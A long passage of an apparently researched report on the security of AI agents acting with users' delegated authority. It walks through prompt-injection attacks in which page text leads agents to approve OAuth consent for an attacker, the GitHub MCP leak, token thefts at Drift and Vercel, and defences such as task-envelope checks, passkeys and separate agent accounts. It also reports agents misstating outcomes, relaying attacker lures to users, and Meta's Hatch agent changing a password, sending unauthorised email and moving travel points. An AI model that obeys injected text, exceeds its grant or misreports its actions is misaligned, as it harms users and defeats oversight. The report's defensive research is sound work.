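Hossen tested the simplest defence, a policy in Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt saying that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted. The consent attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and the agent sent no request in the other three. The agent also failed to complete one of ten approvals the user had asked for.

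The drop from ten to seven could easily be due to chance. If the policy had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear in about one in five comparisons.

The same policy did much better on an earlier version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks completed. That version labelled the attacker's note as untrusted in the page's code, put role names in the web addresses and used the phrase "OAuth consent", which matches the policy's wording. Because the versions differed in several ways, Hossen can't say which differences mattered. Real attackers don't label their text as untrusted, so anyone who tests a defence on labelled pages may badly overrate it.

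### Comparing the request with the task

Hossen's own defence puts the check in the service that records the approval. He calls it the authority envelope gate, and its envelope is a task envelope in the sense used here. It works like this:

1. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives the envelope. For a consent grant this holds the application and the account that the user's task named, and for a webhook it holds the web address. A task that asks only for a summary has an empty envelope.
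2. The agent works as usual, with the same prompt.
3. When an approval arrives, the service looks up the application and the account in its own record of the pending request.
4. The service completes the approval if the envelope contains that pair, and otherwise returns an error page.

The service rejected the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs and completed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it. The 70 rejections follow from the rule, as the zeros did in Hagverdiyev's experiment, because an attack task has an empty envelope. The more informative finding is that the agents sent the request in all 70 attack runs. Some tried again after a refusal, bringing the total to 103 requests, so a check that a second attempt could get past would not have been enough.

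The 73 successes also depended on a correct envelope. In some runs Hossen wrote the envelope by hand, and in others a small program extracted it from the task. That program recognised only the two wordings he used for authorised tasks and returned an empty envelope for anything else. Reading ordinary requests is the hard part, as the work on deriving scopes from tasks found.

The rule also makes it harder for users to delegate the details. If the task is to complete the setup steps in a guide, the service refuses any webhook address from the guide, even a legitimate one, and the user has to restate the task with the address in it. This extra step helps only if the user knows what the address should be, because a user who copies it from the guide without checking could put the attacker's server into the envelope.

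The service compares the submitted scope with the pending request, but not with the user's task. The application chooses its own scope, so an application that the user wanted to approve could ask for far more access than they expected. Hossen says that a real envelope would have to name the scope as well. An attacker could also steer the agent to another page with a similar effect, such as one that creates access keys, and the service would have to check that page too.

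### When the task and the page name different accounts

The near-miss control tests whether the check needs to be this specific. The user's task allowed Billing Export Helper to have access to an account named Billing Workspace Archive. The consent page asked for access to Billing Workspace. Leaving the scope aside, the comparison was:

```
envelope = { (Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace Archive) }
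request  =   (Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace)
```

The request matches the application in the envelope but not the account, so it is outside the envelope. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval anyway in 5 of 5 runs, and the service rejected all 13 of its requests. An envelope that listed only the application would have let them through, as would a check for "approving access" as a general kind of action.

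GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in 8 runs and told the user that the screen showed the wrong account. But it had approved the request in all 8 of its undefended consent runs, where the task was only to write a summary. It seems to check the page against the task fairly well when the task contains something to compare, but it didn't treat the user's silence about approvals as a refusal.

### The agent passes the request on to the user

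The attacker still influenced the agent after the service blocked the approval. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step for its reader, usually in the attacker's words. In two others, the agent reported that it had approved the access, although the service had refused.

A user who follows this advice opens the consent page and presses the button themselves. If the service applies the check only to agents, the approval will go through, and the attacker will succeed through ordinary consent phishing, with the user's own assistant delivering the lure. Hossen didn't test how many people would comply. Some would surely be suspicious, but a next step in a work summary is more persuasive than an email from a stranger.

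He recommends that the service report its decision to the user directly, and that users' software treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page. Clearer error messages may also help. When the service blocked a webhook, the error page said that the address could not be added, and every final answer reported the failure correctly. The consent error said only that the review could not be completed. A good message would name the application, say that the user's task didn't authorise it and warn against approving it by hand.

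### How far the numbers carry

The result of 73 out of 73 is not an estimate of how often commercial agents would approve access for third parties. Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with one author's test pages, one agent kit and one note for each main test. The notes were direct and appeared in the visible body of the page.

Approval rates varied with the model and the wording of the note. On the labelled pages, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, completed the approval in 4 of 10 attack runs, compared with 10 of 10 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 on GPT-5.4. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b approved access in 3 of 3 runs with the direct note and 2 of 3 with the less direct one.

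Commercial agents also have safeguards that this one lacked. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini "aims to" ask the user before it submits a web form, which would cover most consent screens. Claude in Chrome's classifier compares actions with the user's request and might flag an approval when the user asked only for a summary. Neither company has published a test on consent screens, so it is hard to say how much these checks would reduce the rate of approvals.

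### Would a real service ask for a fresh login?

The most obvious objection to Hossen's experiment is that important services require more than a session cookie for some approvals. His server never asked the user to log in again, so the experiment represents only services that accept the existing session at the consent screen.

GitHub does require signed-in users to authenticate again before they authorise a third-party application or create a webhook, according to its *Sudo mode*, so both of Hossen's attacks could have run into a login prompt there. But after a successful login, GitHub doesn't ask again for two hours, and every sensitive action restarts the two-hour period. If a user adds a new access key at 10:00 and an agent reaches a consent screen at 11:30, the agent sees no prompt, and its approval extends the period to 13:30. When it introduced the feature, GitHub (2013) explained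 that it didn't want to make people enter their password constantly, and the compromise was sensible when only the user was clicking.

How GitHub asks users to confirm also matters. Its phone app makes the user type a number from the screen into their phone, which an agent in the browser can't do. Some users can instead confirm with an emailed code, which the agent may be able to read. Staff with centrally managed company accounts mostly get no prompts, because GitHub doesn't hold their credentials. Proof of Presence, a feature in public preview, would make them log in again through their company's sign-in service.

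There is less evidence about Google. Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action* lists actions that may require a further check, including adding a forwarding address in Gmail. Approving a third-party application isn't on the list, but Google presents many of the entries as examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that approval needs no further check. SquareX doesn't mention a fresh login either when it describes how Comet approved access.

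Microsoft takes some of these decisions away from the user. In *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, it announced that, from late 2025, third-party applications would need an administrator's approval to read an organisation's email and Teams content. An agent in an ordinary employee's session can't give that approval, even if a web page persuades it to try. Microsoft had already announced a similar rule for files, but according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025), that rule affects only organisations that kept the default consent policy.

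So real services do demand more than Hossen's server did, but unevenly, and some of their demands would not stop an agent.

### Passwords that the agent can obtain

A password prompt offers little protection if software can fill in the password for the agent, as 1Password for Claude does once the user approves. If 1Password treated GitHub's confirmation page as a sign-in page, it would ask the user to approve the use of a GitHub login. Claude supplies the reason shown on that approval prompt, and might describe the step as part of preparing a summary. The user could approve in good faith without learning that the password would be used to give a stranger's application access.

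Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a product manager, argues that risky approvals should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap. In his example, a test agent that was supposed to file access requests was told that the dashboard's owner was away and tried to grant the access itself, with no attacker involved.

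A passkey tap proves that a person was there, but the person also has to know what they are approving. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes showing a summary of the exact action on the user's phone. The passkey then signs a hash of the data describing that action, so the approval works only for that action. In Hossen's consent test, the phone would have named Billing Export Helper and Billing Workspace, giving the user a fair chance to notice that they had asked only for a summary. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and people may tap without reading, as many did in Yan's study of permission prompts.

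Companies have begun to sell similar products. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that Hypr sends sensitive requests to a supervisor, who approves them with a passkey. Proof lets a website require signed evidence that a particular person approved the terms of an action. The announcements include no test results.

### Getting the envelope to the service

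To use Hossen's check, a service needs to identify sessions driven by an agent and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't influence. His test server could do both from the start. A company that runs its own agents on its own applications could arrange this fairly easily. But to a public website, an agent in the user's own browser looks much like the user.

Ganesan's design offers one possible channel. The user signs a statement in advance that lists the services an agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. The service checks each request against that statement. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a commercial product that lets websites identify agents, restrict what they may do in a customer's account and send approval requests to the customer's phone.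 Both work only for agents that sign in as agents. An agent using the user's session cookie would bypass them, so the service would also have to protect its ordinary consent page with something like a passkey.

A browser filter such as CELLMATE could do the webhook check without the service's help, because the request contains the full address, which the filter could compare with the user's task. The approval request in Hossen's consent test contained only the scope, while the application and the account were in the server's records. A filter could try to read their names from the consent page, but an attacker can register an application under a name that fits the user's task.

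## GitHub and Salesloft: two incidents with delegated tokens

An access token protects a user only if its limits are narrow and nobody steals it. In May 2025, a demonstration on GitHub showed that an agent can leak data when its token gives it too much access. Three months later, a thief used tokens stolen from the sales-software company Salesloft to copy its customers' data, which did not require any AI model to make a mistake.

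### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub stores code in repositories, or project folders, which are either public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by filing an issue. GitHub offers an MCP server, through which an agent can read issues, open files and propose changes without using the website. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account, so the agent can also reach private repositories.

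Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on this arrangement by a security company in Zurich. The researchers used an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones containing personal projects. The attack went like this:

1. They filed an issue on the Pacman repository that contained injected text.
2. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.
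3. Claude read the injected issue and then fetched information from the private repositories.
4. Claude put that information into a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, on the Pacman repository. Anyone could read it there.

The pull request gave away details of the private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and their salary.

Every request used a valid token for something the token allowed, so GitHub had no reason to refuse. Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may visit wouldn't have helped either, because both the private and the public data were on GitHub.

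Claude's desktop app asks the user to approve each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by checking those requests carefully, but Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs, which sells software for protecting agents, published no success rate, so its demonstration shows only that the leak was possible. Newer Claude models resist injected text much better, but a single successful injection with the same token could still expose every private repository.

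### A narrower GitHub token

GitHub already offered fine-grained tokens, which can cover a single repository, as one reader pointed out in a discussion thread titled *GitHub MCP exploited*. With a token for the Pacman repository alone, Claude could still have obeyed the injected text and asked for private files, but GitHub would have refused the request, which would have stopped the leak.

The owner would need to create a new token for each project or keep editing the old one, which is inconvenient. Claude also couldn't do jobs that involve several projects, such as checking whether a bug in the game comes from a private library the game uses. Adding the library to the token would allow this, but an attacker could then steal the library.

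Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for this reason. It suggests leaving the token unchanged and adding a rule that an agent may open only one repository per session. Software between the agent and the MCP server enforces the rule, and the owner doesn't have to choose the repository in advance. The company's sample rule compares the repository named in each tool call with those in earlier calls, so a tool that searched every repository at once would need a separate rule.

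| Arrangement | Could the attack leak private data? | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Token for every repository, reading and writing | Yes | Nothing |
| Token for every repository, reading only | Not through GitHub, though an agent that also had a browser might post the data elsewhere | Comments, fixes and pull requests by the agent |
| Token for the Pacman repository only | No | Work across projects, and some time spent managing tokens |
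| Broad token, one repository per session | No, if the software catches every route | Work across projects within a session |

For someone who mostly works on one project at a time, the single-repository token seems the best choice because GitHub enforces its limit. The session rule protects only users who install it, and anyone who stole the broad token could ignore the rule.

Invariant Labs say that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by patching its server, and the server indeed had no bug to patch. GitHub can still help a good deal by making narrow tokens easy to create. A connector could also withhold issues written by people outside the project. That would have kept the injected text away from Claude, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the task, which was to read what strangers had reported.

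### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft's customers put on their websites. Many had approved OAuth access for Drift to connect it to Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Drift's cloud environment then held a token for each of these customers.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. The intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, copied code from it and used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

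Between 8 and 18 August 2025, the thief used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The queries covered customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and one could return up to 10,000 cases. The thief then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose was to collect these credentials.

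A scope limits which records a program can read, but not what people have written in them. If a customer pasted a password into a support request, a thief who can read the request can also get into whatever the password protects. A chat agent that answers website visitors probably doesn't need thousands of old support cases, so a narrower grant would have limited the damage.

The limits on the tokens did help in one respect. On 9 August the thief used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were at risk, so the thief couldn't open other mailboxes at the same company.

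Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number of victims could lie anywhere between these figures, because companies have little reason to announce a theft that nobody has noticed.

The companies involved cut off access in stages:

- **20 August.** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. Jones, writing in The Register, reports that Salesforce had detected "unusual activity" on systems connected to Drift.
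- **28 August.** Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens. It revoked them and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.
- **5 September.** Salesloft took Drift offline. It had also replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which made any remaining stolen OAuth tokens useless.

The Salesforce tokens therefore worked for the thief for up to 12 days, and the email tokens may have worked for about 19. Short-lived access tokens alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the thief had the refresh tokens too. Sender-constrained tokens would have stopped a thief who copied only the tokens, but an intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might also have been able to use the matching keys.

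Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which a customer creates in the other service and pastes into Drift. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so it had to ask each customer to revoke them by hand in every service. OAuth made the response much faster, because the companies could cancel hundreds of customers' tokens at once without waiting for the customers to act.

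The response also hurt customers whose data was safe. Their websites had no Drift chat until 16 September, and Salesforce temporarily disconnected all Salesloft products as a precaution, although nobody had found evidence of misuse outside Drift.

### "Allow All" at Vercel

A similar break-in in 2026 involved a tool for AI agents. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, disclosed in April that an attacker had entered its internal systems. It traced the break-in to Context.ai, which made an AI tool that a Vercel employee used.

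According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the tool was a workspace where agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. An intruder in Context.ai's cloud environment probably stole the resulting token and used it to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

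Vercel says the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached some customers' environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. The attacker could read those that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Neither company explains how the attacker got from a token to control of a whole account. Broad access to the employee's mailbox, with its password-reset links, would have made the takeover much easier.

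This token was too broad, and it was also stolen. The employee may have wanted only help with documents, but the grant covered far more, and Vercel's settings allowed an employee to make it. Under a rule like Microsoft's, which requires an administrator to approve such requests, someone else could have refused. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, so its security staff had little reason to know that Context.ai had access to their systems.

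Revocation also came late. The security company Trend Micro dates the first malware infection at Context.ai to about February 2026. Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March and shut down the cloud environment, but learned only in April that the intruder had probably taken tokens too. Shutting down the computers that store a token doesn't cancel it, so Google would have kept accepting the token until it expired or someone revoked the grant.

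### Stolen tokens and stolen cookies

Trend Micro identifies the malware at Context.ai as Lumma Stealer. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that this malware family steals session cookies. Such malware copies cookies from the browser's files or memory and sends them to an attacker, who may sell them. The attacker doesn't need a password, and the web developer Helme explains that a stolen cookie also bypasses two-factor login, because the user has already completed it.

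| | Stolen access token | Stolen session cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What the scope covers, which may be one folder or nearly the whole account | Nearly everything the user can do on the site, except actions that require a fresh login |
| Lifetime | Perhaps an hour for an access token, but until someone revokes the grant if the thief also has the refresh token | Until the session ends, perhaps weeks |
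| Visibility | The service can trace requests to one application, but the user sees nothing unusual | Requests look like the user's own, apart from a new device or location |
| Revocation | The user or the service cancels one application's access | The user signs out, or the site ends the session |

A stolen token clearly gives a thief less access than a stolen cookie if the token's scope is narrow. A thief who stole the sample token for the electricity bill, along with its key, could only pay the electricity company once, within ten minutes. But the token that the Vercel employee granted was probably not much safer than a cookie.

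Tokens also tend to be stored together. A thief usually has to infect users' computers one at a time to steal cookies, but a single break-in at Drift yielded tokens for hundreds of companies. A provider that stores tokens for many users' agents is just as attractive a target. Storing the users' cookies in remote browsers instead would be worse, because a thief could do more with each cookie than with a token.

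A token's shorter lifetime helps only if there is no refresh token, and Drift needed one because it worked continuously without its customers present.

The theft was easier to investigate because the thief used Drift's tokens. Salesloft published the network addresses that Drift used and advised its partners to treat a Drift connection from any other address as suspect. The thief had deleted the records of some queries, but companies could still search Salesforce's logs for activity under Drift's name. If the thief had used an employee's cookie, the company would have had to separate the thief's requests from the employee's.

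Little of this helps an ordinary user notice a theft. Drift was already on the customer's list of approved applications, and the list looked the same after the thief had the token. According to SecurityBrief UK, such connections often remain long after setup, and a company's security team may barely know about them.

A site that keeps a record of each session can revoke a cookie at once by deleting the record. Some sites have to wait for the cookie to expire, which is the reason the login company Corbado gives for calling the revocation of ordinary cookies slow. Discovering that someone has copied the cookie is more often the slow part.

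### Cookies that a thief can't renew

Device-bound session cookies deal with the theft itself. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* describes the procedure:

1. The user signs in, and the site asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. The browser creates a pair of keys for that session. The secret key stays in the computer's security chip, and the site receives the public one.
3. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a short time, ten minutes in the explainer's example.
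4. When the browser needs to send a request and the cookie has expired, it holds the request back and contacts a special address on the site.
5. The site sends a challenge. The browser has the chip sign it, and the site checks the signature with the public key.
6. The site issues a fresh cookie, and the browser releases the request.

Suppose the user signs in at 10:00 and malware copies the cookie at 10:04. The thief can use it from another computer until 10:10, when the site requires a signature that the thief can't produce without the user's chip. Some sites allow less time. Report URI, a web-security service, issues cookies that expire after five minutes.

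The rest of the site still checks an ordinary cookie, so a developer only has to change the login and add the new address for renewals. This makes the design far easier to adopt than restricted sessions that would limit an agent to one payment. Google offers it for both personal and business accounts, with no setting to turn it off. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google used an early version, but they don't give a figure.

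Each site still has to add support for DBSC. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025) reports that Apple has announced no plans for it in Safari and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposes it. If the chip is busy or the renewal address doesn't respond, Chrome may fall back on a long-lived cookie where the site has provided one, according to Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. A site that accepts that cookie too readily would let a thief get in with a stolen copy, as before.

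### Why the binding doesn't stop an agent

An agent in the user's browser can misuse a session without stealing anything. Suppose the same user leaves an agent running, and at 10:30 it reads an email with injected text telling it to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The cookie from 10:00 has expired. When the agent clicks to forward the mail, Chrome holds the request, gets a signature from the chip, collects a new cookie and then sends the request. The mail service receives correct proof that the session is still on the user's computer, and forwards the mail.

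W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) lists this kind of case among its non-goals. It says the design won't prevent temporary access while an attacker is on the user's device, because any program running as the user can probably still get signatures. This was written with malware in mind, and the draft treats the limitation as acceptable because malware that has to act on the victim's own computer is easier to catch and loses access once someone removes it.

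That reasoning is less reassuring when a hijacked agent is acting. Antivirus software has no reason to remove an agent that the user installed, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that attacks such as ClaudeBleed cause no unusual login that a security team could notice. The agent may also do its damage in only a minute or two. Even a separate signature for every payment would help only if it required a person's touch, as a passkey does.

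Bound sessions would also affect agents that work in remote browsers. Cookies saved from a bound session would stop working within minutes on another computer, because loading them there looks like theft to a website. Someone would have to sign in again in the remote browser, and if that computer had no suitable chip, Chrome would start an ordinary session. A site could refuse ordinary sessions to keep thieves out, but this would push people towards running agents in their own signed-in browsers, where binding does not prevent misuse.

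## Agents with accounts of their own

An agent in the user's session gets past device binding and most other login checks because the website treats it as the user. People who hire an assistant usually avoid this problem by keeping their own password private, giving the assistant a separate login, and sharing a calendar or folder with that account. An agent can be given its own account in the same way.

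Giving an agent its own account doesn't remove ambient authority, since the agent's login still allows anything the account can do. But the account starts nearly empty, and the owner decides what goes into it.

### A delegate or a collaborator

Many ordinary services already let one account share items with another. The user signs the agent up for its own account, as they would a new colleague, and the agent can reach only public content and the items the user shares with it. The service records the agent's actions under the agent's name, and the user can revoke the agent's access by removing it from the sharing list.

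How well a separate account limits an agent depends on what the service lets people share. In the Pacman attack on GitHub, the agent couldn't have opened the private repositories if the owner had invited a separate agent account to the Pacman repository alone, even with the broadest token that account could issue. GitHub's terms have long allowed a person to keep an extra account for a machine. But a collaborator on a personal repository can change the code as well as read it, so an agent that only needs to read gets too much access.

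Delegated access is much riskier for email. Gmail lets an account holder name a delegate, who can read, send and delete messages but can't change the password. An agent with this access can read every login code and password-reset link in the mailbox, so delegation keeps most of the danger of using the owner's logged-in session. Forwarding selected messages to the agent's own address shares far less.

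Revoking an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already done. If the agent could edit a Drive folder and shared it with a stranger, the stranger may keep access after the agent loses it. View-only access prevents this, though the agent could still copy the contents elsewhere.

### Agent accounts in Windows

A Windows program normally inherits the permissions of the account that started it, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains. An agent that the user starts can therefore open the user's files, including the browser's data files. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a different arrangement for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that the agent runs under its own account, which distinguishes its actions from the user's.

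Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a setting in the preview that testers received. The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. Windows can then create a separate account for each agent, with its own desktop, so the agent can work while the user does something else.

By default, the agent can use programs installed for all users and open folders that every account on the computer can read. It can also ask for access to six of the user's own folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six. Since December 2025, users have been able to choose "always", "ask" or "never" for each agent, but the choice applies to all six folders together. Letting an agent open a bill in Downloads therefore also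 gives it access to Documents, which may contain tax returns. Copying the bill to a public folder would give the agent access to fewer files, but everyone else with an account on the computer could read the bill too.

Microsoft was less definite about logs in the preview. One of its design goals is that agents must produce logs and that Windows "should be able to verify" them with a tamper-evident record. Giving agents separate account names makes this goal easier to reach. The user can shut an agent out of the six folders by choosing "never". Turning off the whole feature also withdraws the separate accounts and desktops.

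Microsoft has since built a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which became generally available on 7 October 2026. Developers list the files, programs and networks an agent may use, and the operating system enforces the list. In Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, the session container comes closest to the earlier preview, because it has a separate account, desktop and clipboard. The process container is lighter and has no separate desktop. On Windows, only process containers produce reports of the operations that the rules refused, so for now agents with their own accounts are harder to audit in this respect. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) adds that Microsoft had postponed to a later release the identity controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's.

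On websites, giving an agent its own Windows account has roughly the same effect as giving it an isolated browser profile. The agent starts signed out because its account normally can't open the user's cookies. If the user then signs it in to their bank, the bank doesn't receive the name of the Windows account.

### Agent identities in Entra

Companies use Microsoft's Entra to manage employees' accounts and decide what each can open. Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in that system. Some services accept only user accounts, so Microsoft also offers an "agent's user account" for agents that have to work as an employee would.

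The company creates this account, links it to one agent and buys it a licence. According to Microsoft's notes for one project, the mailbox and file storage usually appear within 15 minutes but can take a day. Microsoft's documentation explains that the agent gets its own email address and a place in the organisation chart, and that colleagues can mention it in a chat. The agent's software authenticates with the agent's own credentials, without anyone typing a password, and receives access tokens.

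The agent starts with its own mailbox and storage, plus whatever permissions the company assigns. Because Microsoft treats it as a full member of the organisation, it can probably also open anything staff have shared with the whole company, which may be a lot in a large firm.

Entra can apply limits to a specific agent. In October 2026 Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, which are meant to give an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task and to shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that company policies also prevent an agent from obtaining any authority its user lacks, while the user's own access stays the same. An agent that uses its user's session cookie can't be limited separately in this way, because a limit on the session would limit the user too.

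An administrator can stop the agent without locking anyone else out. Rencore's *Agent User*, documentation for a tool that keeps inventories of such accounts, lists a field that shows whether the account can sign in, along with a human manager and human sponsors. Someone still has to notice that an account is no longer needed. Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Microsoft's Agent 365 between its launch in May 2026 and November, and Microsoft (2026) raises the question of who owns each one. According to Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, automatic removal of unused identities was available only as a public preview. A forgotten agent account could be as attractive to a thief as Drift's forgotten connections were.

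### Whose request was it?

A log may identify the agent but not the person who gave the order. An opinion piece in Biometric Update gives the example of Emily, an employee who asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator's account, the log attributes the change to that account. Months later, nobody can find out who requested it or whether anyone approved it.

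Giving the assistant its own name improves the log a little, since an investigator would know that an agent made the change. But an assistant that serves 200 people also needs to record which of them asked for the change. An access token that identifies both the user and the agent can do this. Keycard, which sells identity systems for agents, goes further and ties every action in a session to the original user and request, according to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*. This is the company's own claim, and no test supports it.

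Sharing an agent account creates a security problem as well as a bookkeeping one. Suppose Emily and her manager both share files with the same agent account. Emily could ask the agent to summarise the manager's salary spreadsheet, and the file service would allow it because the agent may open that file. The agent would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An agent in Emily's own session couldn't do this, since the service would check her permissions. A shared agent account therefore needs a rule limiting each request to what the person asking could have used. For a household, it is simpler to give each person a separate agent.

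### Rehearsal, an agent inside one company's product

Some of these benefits are possible without a separate account, if the service can detect when an agent is acting. Token, a security company, built an agent called Rehearsal that answers customers' questions by opening pages, applying filters and filling in forms on Token's own platform. Playtech's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție*, a Romanian report from November 2026 based on an article in The Hacker News, describes Token's examination of the agent. Token found that Rehearsal acted under the user's identity, had the user's access, and made clicks that the platform couldn't distinguish from a person's. Token advises its customers against all three.

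Rehearsal still has no identity of its own and still works in the user's session, but Token changed how the platform treats it:

- While Rehearsal acts, the platform dims and locks the screen, so the user can see that the agent is in control.
- The platform records every action the agent takes, including the ones it blocks.
- The agent can view dashboards but can't change them, even if the user can.
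- It can't save anything until the user approves, it leaves secret fields empty, and it doesn't send requests that the platform has refused.

Recording blocked actions is especially useful. If injected text led Rehearsal to try to change a dashboard, the change would be blocked, but Token would have a record of the attempt. A log of only successful actions would omit it.

Playtech's report doesn't mention an off switch. Since Rehearsal depends on the user's session, signing the user out should stop it. Token can also withdraw the feature from its product at any time. An owner who wanted to stop only the agent and keep working would need a separate setting.

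Token could do this because it controlled both the agent and the website. Rehearsal identifies buttons and fields by their accessibility labels, the descriptions a site provides for screen readers, and Token could ensure they were accurate. An outside agent working in a sales database may fail to identify a field that holds a password or a button that permanently deletes a record.

As with CELLMATE, a limit that runs only on the agent's side is weaker than one the server enforces. Playtech's account includes no attack tests, so it is evidence that the arrangement is practical, but not of how well it resists attacks.

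A bank could build something similar on its own website, with an assistant that reads balances and prepares a payment for the customer to send. That would suit customers who do everything at one bank. The assistant wouldn't find the electricity bill, which is in a mailbox that another company runs.

### The electricity bill with a separate account

For the March bill, the user creates a mailbox for the agent and sets a rule in their own mailbox that forwards messages from the electricity company. The agent can then read the bill but not login codes, reset links or anyone else's mail. It also needs to ignore mail that outsiders send it directly, or a stranger could send it a fake bill. This half of the errand works with almost any mail service.

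The bank is where the design fails. Business accounts often let an owner give a clerk a login that can prepare payments but not send them. Personal accounts seldom offer anything like it. A joint account holder usually gets full rights, and the bank has to check the identity of anyone who opens an account, which an agent can't satisfy. Many banks' terms also assume that each login belongs to one person and forbid the customer to pass it on. (Whether banks and shops will accept agents at all is a separate dispute.)

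The user can try to work around this:

| Arrangement | What the user hands over | What a hijacked agent could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own limited login at the user's bank | Permission to pay one company | Overpay that company | Few consumer banks offer it |
| The user opens a second account with 100 dollars in it | The full login to that account | Pay the 100 dollars to anyone, and perhaps apply for credit in the user's name | The terms may forbid sharing the login |
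| The agent pays with a prepaid card holding 100 dollars | The card number | Spend up to 100 dollars anywhere that accepts the card | The electricity company has to accept cards without a login |
| The agent prepares the payment and the user sends it | Nothing at the bank | Suggest a false payee or amount | The user does much of the work |

The second account has to be at a different bank, because one bank will usually put all of a customer's accounts under the same login. The bank's records will still name the user as the payer, so the user can tell which payments the agent made only because nobody else uses that account. The loss can also exceed 100 dollars if the bank offers an overdraft or a loan to anyone who is signed in.

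The prepaid card looks better where it is possible. Some electricity companies let anybody pay a bill online with just the customer number. The agent then needs no login at the bank or the company, and the user can cancel the card without affecting anything else. The user should give the agent the web address and customer number in advance. If the agent took them from an email, a fake bill could send it to an imitation payment page or get it to pay somebody else's bill.

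Shops have similar gaps. Anyone can usually open an account at a shop, so an agent could order a coffee maker from its own account with a prepaid card. But it wouldn't have the user's discounts, saved addresses or order history, because consumer shops rarely let customers share those without also sharing the ability to buy. Even an agent that only has to check whether a parcel has arrived would need the user's full login.

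### Misusing what the owner shared

A separate account limits what an agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse anything within that limit. This happened several times in Meta's internal tests of Hatch, a consumer agent that can shop and manage mailboxes, with no reported attacker. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* relays The Information's report that Hatch revealed a password stored in a dedicated Gmail account. The separate account would have protected an employee's main mailbox, but not a password stored in the separate account itself.

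In other tests Hatch had access to employees' real accounts. It changed the password of one employee's account on a health-tracking website after getting into Gmail, sent an email without permission, and moved Chase Travel points into a hospitality account during a different task. A dedicated mailbox would probably have prevented the password change if Hatch used a reset message, and an account with no points in it would have prevented the transfer. Neither would have prevented the unwanted email, which would have come from the agent's address instead.

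That last difference helps when the recipient knows the address. A landlord who gets a strange message from "Emily's assistant" may check with Emily before acting on it, but is less likely to question one from Emily's own address. Strangers have no such reason for caution, and a secret sent to them is exposed whichever address it came from.

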